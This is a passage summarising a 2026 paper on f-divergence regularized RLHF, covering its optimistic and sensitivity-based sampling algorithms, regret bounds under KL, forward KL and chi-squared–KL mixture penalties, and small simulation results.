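*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same family of penalties as Li and colleagues, $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[f(u)]$ with $u = \pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The ordinary KL penalty has $f(u) = u\log u$. The paper's theory covers a mixture of chi-squared and KL like the one in χPO, but not a pure chi-squared penalty.

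They propose an optimistic algorithm that compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy and adds an uncertainty bonus to the predicted reward. Its regret grows as $\log T$ when the eluder dimension is fixed, and the choice of penalty changes the bound by a constant factor. The factor depends on how sensitive a response's probability is to its predicted reward. At the optimum, $f'(u)$ equals $\hat r/\beta$ minus a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. If that constant stays fixed, a small increase in $\hat r$ changes $u$ by a relative amount proportional to

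$$\frac{1}{u f''(u)}.$$

This is 1 for the KL penalty and $1/(1+2u)$ for the mixture $u\log u + (u-1)^2$. For the forward KL divergence, it is $u$, so errors have the largest relative effect on responses that the policy already gives much more often than the reference policy does. The regret bound is therefore smaller for the mixture than for KL, and larger for forward KL.

The other algorithm avoids calculating uncertainty from the data. It samples responses in proportion to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/f''(u)$, which favours those whose probabilities would change most if their predicted rewards were wrong. Under the KL penalty, the sampling policy is the greedy policy. Under the mixture, it is more varied than the trained policy. For example, if two responses are equally likely under the reference policy, and the trained policy makes one ten times as likely and leaves the other unchanged, the sampling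 policy gives the favoured response only 1.4 times as often as the other.

In slightly more than half of the rounds, the algorithm also shifts one response toward higher predicted rewards and the other toward lower ones. This helps when the current estimates are so wrong that the basic sampling rule samples important responses too rarely. Wu and colleagues prove that the final policy's shortfall shrinks as $1/T$, but only once $T$ is large enough. They don't show how long the algorithm might take to find a rare good response.

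The simulations use ten responses and a reward model with 25 dimensions. Sampling by sensitivity did best, and greedy sampling was competitive with both new algorithms, as it had been under the KL penalty. Shortfalls were smaller with the mixture of chi-squared and KL than with KL alone. This doesn't show that the policy earned more true reward, because each shortfall is relative to the optimum for its own penalty, and adding a chi-squared term makes the penalty stronger.
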